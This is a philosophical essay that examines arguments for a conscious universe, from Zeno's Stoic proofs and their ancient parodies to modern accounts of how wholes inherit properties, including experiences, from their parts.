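# Could the universe as a whole be conscious? Arguments from conscious parts and from physicalism

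## The argument and three things its conclusion could mean

The part-to-whole argument for a conscious universe is that people are conscious and are parts of the universe, so the universe is conscious, at least in part. Zeno of Citium, who founded Stoicism, gave a version of it around 300 BC, and writers on science and religion still use it. Philosophers usually reply that the conclusion does not follow from these premises as they stand. The dispute involves both philosophy of mind, which covers what sort of thing can be conscious, and metaphysics, which includes the study of how wholes relate to their parts.

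Steve Stewart-Williams, a psychologist who writes about evolution, states the argument clearly for a general audience. *Deconstructing the Conscious Universe* (Cambridge University Press, 2011) traces the idea to his book *Darwin, God and the Meaning of Life*, and he explains it at length in an essay on his website, partly adapted from the book. He argues that the mind depends on the brain, which evolved. The mind also shows signs of having evolved, since fear keeps animals out of danger and sexual desire leads to offspring. He concludes that the mind is a process in matter and so part of nature. Conscious minds are part of the universe, he writes, and "thus the universe itself is partially conscious". He admits that the idea sounds "outlandish in the extreme", but calls it "a straightforward implication of evolutionary theory".

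Without the biology, the argument has four lines:

1. Conscious minds are the activity of brains.
2. Brains, and the animals that have them, are parts of the universe.
3. So some parts of the universe are conscious.
4. So the universe is conscious, at least partially.

The argument moves from part to whole between lines 3 and 4. Everything up to line 3 concerns brains and animals. A reader commenting under the essay identified the same step as the place "where mysticism begins to infect it". A bad inference of this kind is called the fallacy of composition, though some inferences from parts to wholes are good.

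Evolution matters less to the argument than Stewart-Williams suggests. Line 3 would be just as true if brains had appeared by chance. How the conscious parts came to exist has no bearing on whether the whole shares their consciousness.

### The terms

Whether line 4 is true depends on what "conscious" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, the dominant definition in analytic philosophy is that a thing is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, however basic. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. In a toothache, a dentist can see the decay and could in principle measure the nerve activity, but the phenomenal part is the hurting. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in The Brains Blog's *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (2019), distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from abilities that the word "consciousness" also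 covers, such as introspection, verbal report and planning. The fact that the universe does not report or plan in any ordinary sense therefore does not by itself settle whether it feels anything.

A subject is the thing that has an experience, as a patient has an ache. We normally count subjects in whole numbers. *Combining Minds*, a review of Roelofs's book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, remarks that we do not imagine an entity being "one-eighth conscious" or a room containing 1.75 subjects. This makes "partially conscious" an odd phrase.

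Mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, uses the word "part" broadly. It covers the handle of a mug, the left half of a cake and the first act of a play, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) explains. On nearly every theory, parts of parts are parts. A cat's nose is part of its head and so part of the cat. Likewise, a brain is part of its owner, of the Earth and of the universe. Line 2 therefore needs no controversial assumption.

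But line 2 needs no argument because "part" in this sense implies so little. A brain can be part of the universe without doing any job in it. In a narrower sense, a part is a working component, and then the rule about parts of parts can fail. A handle is a working part of a door, and the door is a working part of a house, but the handle is not a working part of the house. Someone who wants a brain's being "part" of the universe to support line 4 may well have this narrower sense in mind. If so, line 2 needs an argument of its own.

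The whole in question could be the cosmos, which Schaffer (2010), in *Monism*, defines as the largest actual concrete object, the one that has every actual concrete object as a part. He means the material cosmos, and he notes that some philosophers deny that there is any such object. Astronomers often use "universe" for something smaller, the observable universe, which is the region whose light has had time to reach us. That region is a strange candidate for a thing with its own mind because it is centred on the observer, so astronomers in another galaxy would have a different one.

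"The universe" can also mean everything physical at one moment, or everything physical over all of history. Stewart-Williams tells a story in which the universe lies unconscious for billions of years and then begins to wake, which makes sense only if the universe is something that changes. The whole of history doesn't change; it just has earlier parts without consciousness and later parts with it. These differences don't affect line 3, since people are in the universe on all of these definitions. They might affect line 4, because a single experience spread over all of space and time would require far more of physics than one confined to a region whose parts can affect each other.

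Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything is physical, or at least that the physical facts determine all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture printed in dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Physicalists think that minds depend on the physical facts in the same way.

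Panpsychism is the view that consciousness, usually in very simple forms, is a basic feature found throughout matter. A panpsychist holds that a rock's smallest parts have some minimal experience but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, need not hold that the rock itself has any. Likewise, a panpsychist need not hold that the universe as a whole is conscious. Cosmopsychism, the view that the universe itself has a mind, is a further claim.

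### Three readings of "the universe is conscious"

A fence is partially green if some of its boards are green, but a person is partially awake if the whole person is somewhere between asleep and awake. Line 4 could be meant in either sense, and the argument looks much better if readers don't notice the ambiguity.

The philosopher Donnchadh O'Conaill makes a similar point against Roelofs in *Putting our minds together* (2020). He argues that to be partly such-and-such is only to have a part that is such-and-such. If one member of a group is looking at a sunset, we may say that the group is partly undergoing that visual experience, but this only means that one of its members is undergoing it, which is very different from the group itself seeing the sunset.

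The weakest reading of line 4 is **containing consciousness**, meaning that conscious things exist somewhere in the universe. A lift with three passengers contains consciousness in this sense. Anyone who believes that the universe and other people exist should accept this reading. Lines 1 to 3 establish it, because it restates line 3 with "the universe" moved to the front of the sentence.

A middle reading is **inherited consciousness**, on which the universe itself has the experiences that its conscious parts have. If you have a toothache, the universe has that very toothache. To get this from line 3, the argument needs another premise about when wholes have the experiences of their parts. Roelofs supplies a candidate called Experience Inheritance: whenever a part of an aggregate has an experience, the aggregate has the same experience. If this principle is true and the universe counts as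 an aggregate, line 4 follows from line 3.

Roelofs gives an obvious case against it in an earlier post, The Brains Blog's *2. Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*. The solar system contains a conscious brain but is not itself conscious, "at least in any everyday sense", so having a conscious part is not enough. Yet a person does seem to share the experiences of the brain inside them. The difference is that your brain controls what you do and responds to what happens to you, whereas it has virtually no effect on what the solar system does. Roelofs therefore also offers a conditional principle that a whole shares a part's experience to the extent that the experience is sensitive to, controls and is coordinated with what goes on in the rest of the whole. Under this principle, the universe shares next to none of a brain's experience, because a brain affects the galaxies even less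 than it affects the solar system.

Roelofs accepts both principles, but for different kinds of consciousness. The conditional one applies to the rich, cognitive kind that people usually care about. The unconditional one applies to bare phenomenal consciousness, and the case for it in the 2019 post rests on panpsychism. If consciousness is as fundamental as mass, then any whole made of conscious matter should have some consciousness, just as any whole made of things with mass has mass. On that view the solar system is conscious after all, in a very thin sense, and so is a table. This is a serious position, but it goes well beyond evolutionary theory, and Stewart-Williams, who counts rocks and potato peelers as unconscious, gives no sign of accepting it.

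Inheritance faces a further difficulty, unrelated to size. Experiences seem to be private, and it is hard to see how something else could have the same toothache you have. In the thesis *Combining Minds*, Roelofs treats this as the core difficulty for the project and answers that a weaker kind of privacy is enough, one that lets a whole share the experiences of its part. Anyone who rejects that answer must also reject inherited consciousness for the universe.

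On the strongest reading, the universe is a **cosmic subject**, with one unified experience of its own. O'Conaill illustrates unity with someone who hears the radio while tasting coffee. There is something it is like for that person to have the sound and the taste together. Suppose instead that a woman in Lisbon has the sound and a man in Osaka has the taste, so that neither has both. If experiences pass up to wholes, the universe has the sound and it has the taste, and each makes line 3 true. But it does not follow that there is anything it is like to have both at once.

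Close cooperation between the two people probably wouldn't help. In the discussion under the earlier post, Roelofs suggests that two well-trained people could steer one robot very smoothly with no more unity among their experiences than ordinary social life involves. So the case for a cosmic subject has to include an account of what binds experiences into one, in addition to any principle of inheritance, and Roelofs admits to having no developed theory of this even for the two halves of a brain. A cosmic subject's experience might also bear no resemblance to human experiences such as a toothache or the taste of coffee. If so, the existence of human minds is rather poor evidence that such a subject exists.

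### How "the universe knows itself" changes its meaning

Popular versions of the argument tend to start from the claim that the universe contains consciousness and end close to the claim that the universe is a conscious subject. The word "itself" causes most of the confusion. Stewart-Williams writes that when we contemplate the universe, "part of the universe becomes conscious of itself". But when an astronomer contemplates the universe, one part of the universe becomes aware of the universe. The universe would be aware of itself only if the subject that is aware were the universe rather than the astronomer.

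After that, the sentences describe the universe itself rather than a part of it. Before there were minds, "the universe itself had no idea that it existed". Later it had "some glimmering awareness", and it is now in a "semi-conscious state". We describe a patient coming round from an anaesthetic in this way. Such language suits a single subject that is partly conscious, and fits badly with something that merely has conscious beings living in it.

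People often say that a whole does something when they mean that its parts do. "The whole cinema laughed" means that the audience laughed. Stewart-Williams's essay can be reworded in the same way with little loss. For billions of years nothing in the universe knew that the universe existed. One day that may be true again, which would be a shame. This version keeps the essay's history and its worry about the future, and loses only the outlandish part. Evolutionary theory supports the claim that the universe contains consciousness, but not the essay's more outlandish claims.

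Some uses of the slogan are harder to rewrite than others. Stewart-Williams quotes Carl Sagan's description of humans as "the stuff of the cosmos examining itself", which can be read as a remark about what astronomers are made of. The Zen teacher David Loy asks whether his desire to awaken is "the urge of the cosmos to become aware of itself". An urge has to belong to something, and if this one belongs only to Loy, the sentence means only that he has a desire. He is plainly asking more than that.

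### What physicalism adds

Physicalism seems to help by ruling out one way line 3 could be false. If minds were immaterial souls and "the universe" meant everything physical, the universe could be wholly unconscious, with minds existing outside it. Physicalism rules this out because it makes minds part of the physical universe. Galen Strawson, in *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience, and the content of the experience?*, asks us to assume materialism and consider Louis, a representative human being. Everything about Louis is then physical, including his conscious experience, so a complete inventory of the physical world would include his headaches.

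The main reason for believing this is an argument about causes, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises. Everything that happens in the physical world has a physical cause, if it has a cause at all. Beliefs and desires cause people to act. So beliefs and desires are physical. The entry describes physicalism as near-universal in cognitive science and philosophy. That looks too strong for philosophy, since Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?* cites surveys in which slightly more than half of academic philosophers support physicalism and about a third reject it. Consciousness is one of the main things they disagree about.

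The argument does not need physicalism, though. Property dualists hold that human beings are physical things with some non-physical mental properties. On their view, the physical universe also contains conscious things, so line 3 still holds.

If physicalism is true, the physical facts determine whether the universe as a whole is conscious. It doesn't follow that the universe is conscious, even given that some of its parts are. Similarly, the dots in a picture determine both whether one corner is symmetrical and whether the whole picture is, but a picture with a perfectly symmetrical corner can be lopsided overall.

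So the argument is incomplete without an account of which properties pass from parts to wholes, and whether consciousness is one of them. It is also unclear whether the universe is a single thing of the kind that could have an experience, or whether one subject can be part of another. Any consequences physicalism has for very large systems will depend on what it takes for a physical system to be conscious, and on whether the universe is organised in that way.

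## The Stoic proof that the world is sentient, and the replies to it

Stewart-Williams gives no premise about when a whole shares the properties of its parts. Zeno of Citium gave one more than two thousand years earlier. None of Zeno's books survives, but Cicero, in *De Natura Deorum*, a dialogue of 45 BC about the gods, has a Stoic called Balbus recite the proof:

1. Nothing without sensation has a sentient part.
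2. The world has sentient parts.
3. So the world is not without sensation.

The proof is valid. If the world had no sensation, then by line 1 it could have no sentient parts, but by line 2 it has some. Almost nobody disputes line 2, so the main question is whether line 1 is true. Line 1 is an unconditional inheritance principle, like the one Roelofs accepts for bare phenomenal consciousness.

If "not without sensation" means only that the world contains consciousness, line 1 is true but trivial. Balbus needs more than that, because he goes on to conclude that the world is wise, happy and a god. His conclusion requires the world itself to have sensations, and on that reading line 1 looks false. An army has thousands of sentient parts, but hardly anyone thinks that the army itself feels cold in addition to its soldiers.

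Replacing sensation with folly in line 1 also makes trouble for the proof. The Stoics thought that nearly everyone is a fool. If nothing free of folly has a foolish part, and the world has foolish parts, then the world is not free of folly. Balbus can't accept that, because he holds that the world is perfectly wise. He would have to explain why having sentient parts makes the world sentient when having foolish parts doesn't make it foolish.

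Pain raises a similar difficulty. Velleius, the Epicurean in the dialogue, points out that a person feels pain when even a tiny part of the body is harmed. He argues that the earth is part of the world, and the sun scorches some of it while other parts are frozen, so a world that is a god ought to be in pain. A Stoic could reply that a desert isn't an injury, but that doesn't address the pains people feel, such as toothaches, which the world would also feel.

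Carneades, who led Plato's old school, the Academy, in the second century BC, made a different argument about pain. He argued that whatever has sensation can feel pain, and whatever can feel pain can perish, so no living thing lasts for ever. In Book 3, Cicero has Cotta, a Roman priest who follows the Academy, present this argument. It does not refute Zeno's conclusion but makes it less attractive, because a sentient world would be mortal.

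The Stoics had already accepted part of that. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, a history of philosophy probably from the third century AD, reports their argument that the world must perish because its parts do. This is another inference from parts to whole, and a poor one, since a choir can outlive all its original singers. But the Stoics also held that the soul of the universe is indestructible, and Carneades's argument does count against that.

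### Did Zeno mean every whole?

His wording covers every whole, armies included. Stoic physics suggests a narrower principle, which is much easier to defend.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* calls the school's view of what exists radically materialist. The Stoics held that only bodies exist, because only bodies can act or be acted on. They concluded that the soul is a body too, since it moves our limbs. Zeno defined it as a warm breath. Their reasoning is close to the modern causal argument for physicalism, and it makes minds part of the physical world.

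The Stoics called the active stuff in the world *pneuma*, or breath. It runs through every other body and moves outward and inward at once. The outward movement gives a thing its qualities and the inward movement holds it together, which puts it under a kind of tension. In a stone, breath only holds the stone together. In a plant it also produces growth, and in an animal it is the soul. The Stoics thought two bodies could fill the same place, so breath could pervade the whole cosmos. Diogenes Laertius gives their example of a drop of wine that spreads through the whole sea. On this view, a human soul is a fragment of one enormous soul.

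The Stoics distinguished an animal from an army by how the parts are connected. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of about AD 200, records the distinction in *Against the Physicists*. For the Stoics, animals and plants are unified bodies, while a ship consists of things fastened together and an army of things that stay separate. If all the soldiers but one die, the survivor's body is unharmed, but a cut finger affects the whole person. The Stoics called this mutual influence among a body's parts sympathy. They thought the world showed it too, so they classed the world with the animals.

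Balbus's examples of sympathy are the tides, which follow the moon, and the plants that flower and die back with the seasons. He thinks all this could not continue without a single divine breath running through everything.

On the narrower reading, line 1 means only that no *unified* thing without sensation has a sentient part, so the army is no longer a counterexample. It is hard to find another, because the familiar unified things with sentient parts, if there are any, are animals, and animals are sentient. Defenders of the proof must then show that the world is one body in the way a cat is.

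Balbus gives his own proof, which fits this reading. He argues that every complex natural thing has a ruling part, such as the mind in a human being or the roots in a tree. The world is a complex natural thing, so it has one too. Some parts of the world have sensation and reason, so the ruling part must have them in a higher form. On this argument, the world is sentient because its ruling part is sentient, not merely because it contains a mouse.

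So Zeno's wording is unrestricted, but the physics his school built around it supports a more careful claim. We don't know whether Zeno himself would have exempted armies. The fully developed theory of breath and tension was probably the work of his successors, above all Chrysippus, the school's third head.

The careful version also has problems. The ruling part need not be cleverer than what it rules. The sun's gravity keeps the Earth and its people in orbit, but that is no reason to infer that gravity can think. Balbus takes the ruling element to be heat, citing the warm pulse in the arteries, the sparks from struck stones, and torn-out animal hearts that flicker like flames. In Book 3 Cicero has Cotta reply that bodies also die from lack of moisture or air, and from too much heat.

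Cotta's reply about sympathy is better. He accepts that the parts of the world influence one another but denies that a divine breath has to arrange this. The more these connections arise by themselves, he says, the less reason there is to credit them to a mind. He also denies that the regular movements of the stars show that they are gods, since some fevers, which nobody considers divine, return with perfect regularity every third or fourth day.

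The Stoic Boethus also disagreed. Diogenes Laertius reports that he denied that the world is a living thing and took the substance of God to be the sphere of the fixed stars, which is only part of the world. Diogenes doesn't give Boethus's reasons, but the position suggests that a philosopher could work within Stoic physics, with people as living parts of the world, without concluding that the world itself is alive.

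A modern physicalist can stop there even more easily. Physicalists agree with the Stoics that minds are bodily, but the Stoic active principle is identical with God and rational from the start, whereas physics textbooks don't describe electrons as rational. So the Stoics' argument for a thinking world relied not only on materialism but also on a physics that already included an intelligent material.

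Sinatti (2023), in *Cosmology and Psychology in Stoicism*, disputes that last point. He says most scholars treat the cosmic mind as either a metaphor or a basic ingredient of the system. He argues instead that it emerges from sympathy, and that the world's perception then unifies the world by letting it represent itself as a subject. If he is right, the Stoics were closer to modern physicalists than they seem. They would also have to avoid circularity, because the world's unity can be evidence that it perceives only if some of that unity exists before the perception begins.

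David Hume revisited the idea that the world is an animal in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). The sceptic Philo suggests that the world resembles a living body, because matter circulates through it, damage gets repaired, and a close sympathy connects its parts. He offers this as a rival to the idea of a designer outside the world. Cleanthes, a character who shares his name with Zeno's successor, replies that the resemblance fails in the most important respects. He says the world looks more like a vegetable than an animal, since it has no sense organs, no seat of thought and no single source of movement.

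This reply directly challenges the careful version of Zeno's proof. A vegetable is unified too, so unity without sense organs or anything like a brain is weak evidence of sensation. The Stoics did have an answer about the seat of thought. The original Cleanthes placed it in the sun, which was more plausible when people thought there was only one sun.

### Flutes on an olive tree

Balbus then gives a second proof from Zeno. Nothing lifeless and irrational can give birth to something alive and rational. The world gives birth to living, rational beings, so the world is alive and rational. Zeno adds that if an olive tree grew flutes that played tunes, we would surely credit the tree with some knowledge of flute-playing.

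This proof is independent of the first, so someone can reject either and keep the other. The first would work even if people had always existed, and the second would work even if people left the world after it made them.

The flutes make the second proof look stronger than it is. We know that flutes come from people who know how to make them, so if a tree grew flutes, we would suspect that such knowledge was involved. But rational beings usually come from parents, who don't know how to build a brain. Hume's Philo makes this point in a later part of the *Dialogues*, where he notes that a tree passes on its organisation to its seedlings without understanding it. In everyday experience, we see reason arise from birth and growth, but never see birth and growth arise from reason.

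Evolution is a further problem for the proof, because if natural selection produced minds from ancestors that had none, Zeno's premise is false as he meant it. Stewart-Williams relies on evolution to show that minds are part of nature, so he can't also use Zeno's second proof, and he doesn't appear to want to.

Cotta replies with a parody in Book 3. Balbus has insisted that nature can't produce things unlike itself. By that rule, Cotta argues, the world must be a harpist and a flute-player, since it produces both. A Stoic can answer that a cause need not have every skill its products have, only the reason from which people develop those skills. That is a fair answer to the parody, but it gives up the general rule that causes resemble their effects, so Balbus needs some other argument that reason can only come from reason.

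None of these replies would refute the narrower principle that experience of any kind can't come from something with no experience in it. Galen Strawson defends a similar principle today. But it wouldn't show that the world is a single subject, since the experience could be in the world's parts.

### Nothing is better than the world

Zeno's third proof relies on the world's superiority rather than on its parts or origins: what has reason is better than what lacks it, and nothing is better than the world, so the world has reason. Diogenes Laertius reports a version about life, with "animal" in place of "having reason", and Balbus says the same pattern shows the world to be wise, happy and eternal.

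Zeno's contemporary Alexinus noticed that Zeno's argument extends easily to other qualities. In his parody, preserved by Sextus, what is poetic is better than what is not, and nothing is better than the world, so the world is a poet. Cotta uses the same pattern to argue that the world must be literate, and by further steps an orator, a mathematician and a philosopher.

The Stoics had a good reply, which Sextus also records. They said Zeno was talking about what is better without exception. Having reason meets that standard, but being a poet doesn't, since Archilochus wrote poems and Socrates didn't, yet Archilochus was not the better man. So Alexinus refutes the general rule that the world has every quality worth having, but the Stoics can abandon that rule and keep the proof.

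Cotta's example of the ant is harder to answer. He says that nothing on earth is better than Rome, yet nobody infers that Rome has a mind. Nor does anyone rank an ant above the city because the ant has sensation and memory and the city has neither. If Cotta is right, having a mind is not better without exception either, and the Stoic reply to Alexinus fails because it assumes that it is.

The ant example shows that the argument depends on what "better" means. Cotta agrees that nothing is more beautiful than the world or more useful to us, but he rejects the claim that nothing is wiser. Someone who doubts that the world thinks has no reason to grant that it is wiser than everything that does, and in any other sense of "better" the conclusion doesn't follow.

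Balbus tries to close the gap with an argument about parts. He says that no part of your body is worth as much as you are, so the whole world must be worth more than any part of it. If the world had no wisdom, a wise human being would be worth more than the world. But a whole can get its value from a part. A locket with a diamond in it is worth at least as much as the diamond, even if the rest of the locket is worth less. Similarly, the world could be worth at least as much as the wise people in it without being wise itself.

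The example of Rome also poses a problem for Zeno's *first* proof, although Cotta never uses it that way. If the citizens are parts of the city, then the city has sentient parts but no sensation, which line 1 rules out. A Stoic would answer that a city is a collection, not a unified body. Cotta doesn't reply directly to the proof from sentient parts in what survives of Book 3, and the best-known ancient parodies target neighbouring proofs.

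### Where our minds came from

Balbus borrows one more argument from Socrates. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates asks a man who doubts the gods whether he thinks he alone has any wisdom. The man's body contains a little earth and a little water, and there is far more of both outside it. Socrates asks whether he supposes that mind, alone of all his ingredients, exists nowhere else and that he got it by luck.

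Plato gives Socrates a similar argument in the *Philebus*. The fire in us is small and weak compared with the fire in the universe, which feeds it, and the same is true of the other ingredients of our bodies. Socrates then asks where our bodies could have got their souls if the body of the universe, which has the same ingredients in a finer form, had no soul.

The argument is good if mind is a kind of stuff, because someone who finds a little of a stuff can reasonably wonder where the rest is. But if mind is something that stuff does when suitably arranged, the argument fails, since our having minds doesn't require a larger supply of mind elsewhere.

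Cotta's reply depends on this difference. He asks where we got speech, numbers and music, and whether we should suppose that the sun talks with the moon when they pass close to each other. Nature produces these abilities, he says, by its own movements and changes. Sextus reports a cruder parody, in which the world must also contain large amounts of bile and phlegm because we have a little of each. He also records a defence, that Socrates was asking about simple ingredients such as earth and water, while bile is a compound of them.

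That defence works against bile, but it shows that the argument assumes mind is like earth and water rather than like bile. The Stoics believed this because they took the soul to be a portion of the breath that fills the cosmos. A physicalist who thinks that minds depend on the organisation of brains will say that mind is more like bile. A panpsychist might agree with the Stoics. But even if there were a large supply of mental stuff outside us, it needn't all belong to one mind, just as the world's water needn't all be in one lake.

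Early in Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo objects to making "this little agitation of the brain which we call thought" the model for the whole universe. He argues that thought is one working principle among many, along with heat and cold and attraction and repulsion, and that we have found it only in a tiny corner of the universe. We can't draw conclusions about the whole from such a small part, just as we can't learn how a man comes to exist by watching a hair grow.

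Philo is attacking the argument for a designer, which is not quite Zeno's argument. His objection works best against arguments that take human minds as a sample of what the universe is like, such as the Socratic one. It is weaker against the proof from sentient parts, because Zeno never claims that the human part is typical. If line 1 were true, a single sentient shrimp would be enough to show that the universe is sentient, however large the rest of it is.

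### What a parody can show

A parody keeps an argument's form but changes its subject so that the conclusion is absurd. If the new premises are true, the form must be invalid. Zeno's proofs are valid, so the parodies have to challenge his premises. They do this by showing that a general principle behind a premise is false, such as the principle that the world has every talent its inhabitants have. The defender can then look for a narrower principle that covers the original case but not the absurd one. The Stoics did this with Archilochus and with bile, and it is legitimate as long as there is an independent reason to accept the narrower principle.

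A parody cannot show that the world is not sentient, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Arguing that the conclusion is false requires separate premises, such as those Carneades used to argue from sensation to pain and from pain to death.

Ancient readers disagreed about how far Carneades meant to go. Cotta says Carneades wasn't trying to abolish the gods, only to show that the Stoics had explained nothing about them. Sedley, in *Carneades' theological arguments*, thinks this reading is a later attempt to make Carneades respectable for Roman readers. In Sextus's version, the arguments end with the conclusion that there are no gods. Sedley thinks Carneades designed them to balance the arguments that gods exist, so that his listeners would suspend judgement.

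After his jokes about the literate world and the flute-playing world, Cotta fairly says that Zeno has given no reason to think the world rational or even alive. But Cicero then has him add, "Therefore the world is not god," which doesn't follow from the failure of Zeno's argument.

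## When a whole has the properties of its parts

Zeno's proof began with a rule about wholes and parts, and the modern argument needs a similar rule. Critics often accuse such arguments of the fallacy of composition, which is concluding that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) quotes a stock example from a 1973 logic textbook by Howard Kahane. If all the parts of a machine are light, it doesn't follow that the machine is light. The fallacy of division is the reverse mistake, such as arguing that a person's toenails must be conscious because the person is.

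Kahane thought that serious real-life examples of the fallacy were unusual, and *The Fallacy of Composition* (2015) describes the subject as little studied by theorists and illustrated in textbooks with trivial examples. Calling an inference a fallacy of composition doesn't refute it, because many inferences of the same form are good. Palomar College's logic page *Distributive Fallacy* gives the example of a desk whose writing surface, back, shelves and sides are all wooden, so the desk is wooden too. On this account, the inference can fail for properties that a whole has because its parts interact. For example, a car won't run with a carburettor meant for a different model, even if every part is in perfect order.

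That diagnosis doesn't fully explain the light machine, since a thousand light parts can be heavy together without interacting. *The fallacies of Composition and Division Revisited* instead distinguishes absolute properties from relative ones, and properties that depend on structure from those that don't. "Light" is relative, because a light machine is much heavier than a light screw. "Square" depends on structure, because square tiles can make a floor of almost any shape. "Wooden" is absolute and doesn't depend on structure, so if all the parts of a desk are wooden, the desk is wooden too.

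Even "wooden" passes only because *all* the main parts are wooden. A steel desk with one wooden drawer knob is a steel desk. The argument about the universe starts from a few conscious parts, and on most views nearly all the rest of the universe is unconscious, so it needs a much stronger rule:

*If a part of x is F, then x is F.*

This rule requires only one part to have F for the whole to have it. The argument is valid when F is "conscious", so the remaining question is whether the rule is true for consciousness. The rule is true for some properties and false for others.

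### From dents to punches

Location passes from part to whole. If your foot is in the doorway, you are in the doorway. Roelofs's thesis *Combining Minds* cites the metaphysicians Peter van Inwagen, who calls this self-evident, and Theodore Sider, who says that everyone accepts it. You aren't *wholly* in the doorway, but Sider answers that being wholly in a place means being there and nowhere else, and that only the simpler property of being there passes from the foot to the person.

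Mass is similar. If your brain has a mass of 1.5 kilograms, it follows that you have some mass, and at least 1.5 kilograms of it, but not that you have exactly 1.5 kilograms. To get your exact mass, you have to add the mass of the rest of your body.

A car with a dented roof is a dented car. It has one dent, which belongs to the roof and to the car alike, and a garage that charged for two would be cheating. Roelofs hopes that experiences can work like this, so that a whole can have an experience of its part without there being a second experience. (Whether two subjects really can share an experience is a separate dispute.)

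Being square breaks the rule, because a shirt with a square pocket isn't square.

Metabolising alcohol is more complicated. If your liver is breaking down alcohol, so are you. But suppose there is an object made up of you and the CN Tower in Toronto. It contains your liver but has no metabolism, so Roelofs denies that the object metabolises alcohol.

Being punched follows the same pattern, in an example Roelofs takes from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. When Jimmy punches Johnny on the nose, he punches Johnny but not the galaxy, although the nose is part of both. According to Kriegel, this is because the nose is connected much more tightly to the rest of Johnny than to the rest of the galaxy.

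Roelofs says that a whole inherits a property if it has the property simply because one of its parts does. A whole inherits location unconditionally, whatever the rest of the whole is like. It inherits properties like being punched and metabolising alcohol conditionally, only if the part is suitably connected to the rest. It doesn't inherit squareness in either way.

### Additive and systemic properties

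Roelofs explains why location passes from part to whole more easily than squareness by distinguishing additive properties from systemic ones. An additive property implies nothing about the rest of the thing that has it, while a systemic property depends on everything else about its bearer. "Maria ate some of the cake" can be read either way. If "some" means at least a slice, the property is additive, because she may have eaten the rest as well. If it means a slice *and no more*, the property is systemic, because another slice would make the statement false.

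Shapes are systemic because they are defined partly by the points an object doesn't occupy. A ball occupies all the points within a certain distance of its centre and no others. If you glue the ball to a broom handle, the resulting object inherits the ball's location, because it still occupies all of those points, but not its roundness, because it also occupies others.

The term "electric charge" covers both additive and systemic properties. Roelofs suggests that we confuse the two when a neutral object with a positive part and an equally negative part seems not to inherit its parts' charges. The object has a positive and a negative component charge, which are both additive, and a net charge of zero, which is systemic.

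Some properties also change their meaning depending on what has them. "Releases acid" means "releases acid from itself", so your stomach lining releases acid when the acid passes into your stomach, but you don't, because the acid stays inside you.

Roelofs then applies the distinction to the punch. When Johnny's nose is squashed, the galaxy changes too, because some of its matter has moved. If that movement is the additive core of being punched, the galaxy inherits it. But the galaxy lacks the systemic part. The blow is a prominent event in Johnny, with effects throughout his body, and it may threaten his health, whereas it is neither prominent nor harmful in the galaxy. Perhaps every case of conditional inheritance consists of an additive core, which the whole always inherits, and a systemic role that the core must then play. Roelofs leaves open the possibility that conditional inheritance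 is instead basic and has no such core.

If having an experience is like being dented, the universe is literally conscious because some of its parts are. If it is like being square, having conscious parts does not make the universe conscious. If it is like being punched, the universe might have the additive core of experience without having experience in the usual full sense. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, may well deny that experience has any such core, since they think nothing remains for the universe to inherit once that role is removed.

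### The easy case

Roelofs begins with "the easy case," in which inheritance looks almost obvious. A closely connected whole has exactly one conscious part, which controls what the whole does and has perceptions caused by what happens elsewhere in the whole. Roelofs thinks the whole then has exactly the experiences of that part.

The human body, as most materialists describe it, fits this description, with the brain as the conscious part. So does the human being as traditional dualists describe it, made of a body and an immaterial soul. Not everyone accepts the conclusion. A materialist can hold that only the brain is conscious, or only the whole body, and a dualist can say that only the soul is. Still, it would be odd to tell someone with a toothache that their brain is suffering but they are not.

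The philosopher Philip Goff has defended the principle that the existence of some subjects never guarantees the existence of another, which seems to rule this out. Roelofs points out that Goff nevertheless makes an exception. Goff imagines a physical copy of a human being that has no complex human experience except in one microscopic part, which has all of it. He says it is inconceivable that the whole creature would lack such experience, because giving the experiences to the part already gives them to the whole. Roelofs reports that Goff might escape the tension by saying that the whole has them only in a derivative sense.

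The easy case shows at most that wholes *can* inherit experiences. It offers little encouragement about the universe, which no brain controls.

In the posts on The Brains Blog, Roelofs turns these thoughts into the two principles from the opening section. According to Experience Inheritance, a whole has every bare experience that any of its parts has. Under Conditional Experience Inheritance, a whole has a part's experience only to the extent that the experience guides and responds to events in the rest of the whole.

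The second principle also covers harder cases. Roelofs imagines a body with one brain in its head and another in its foot. The whole person has only the head brain's experiences if that brain alone runs the body, but has both brains' experiences if they run it together.

### From a brain to the universe

Suppose that a brain has a toothache, and follow the ache outwards through larger and larger wholes.

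Both principles imply that the person has the ache. Signals from the tooth reach the brain, and the ache causes the person to put a hand to their jaw and then call a dentist.

The next case is the object made up of the person and the kitchen chair they are sitting on. Under Experience Inheritance, this object also has the whole ache. Under the conditional principle, it shares the ache to some extent, but less fully than the person does. Most of the object is the person's body, which the brain controls, but nothing in the chair responds to the ache, and a crack in a chair leg doesn't affect the ache. If the chair were a powered wheelchair that its occupant steered, the combined object would presumably share more of the ache, since the principle has no sharp cut-off at the skin.

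By the time we reach the galaxy, the conditional principle leaves almost nothing of the ache, and the universe gets even less.

Someone who believes in a partially conscious universe might reply that even a tiny share of the ache counts. But the object made up of your brain and the planet Neptune would also have a tiny share, and few people would call it partially conscious. Similarly, when Jimmy punches something in the galaxy, we don't say that he punched the galaxy very slightly.

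Under Experience Inheritance, the universe has the same ache as the brain, at full strength, just as a dent is equally deep whether we ascribe it to the car door or the whole car. Of Roelofs's two principles, only this one extends a literal experience to the whole universe.

### The cost of making the rule true by definition

Changing what a word means can make a rule about parts and wholes true. If "square" meant "has a square part", a shirt with a square pocket would be "square", and the rule would hold for squareness. Roelofs calls this kind of principle a boring tautology. Roelofs also imagines a demographer who counts the children of Christians as Christians, whatever the children believe. The resulting figure may be useful, but it doesn't measure the children's faith.

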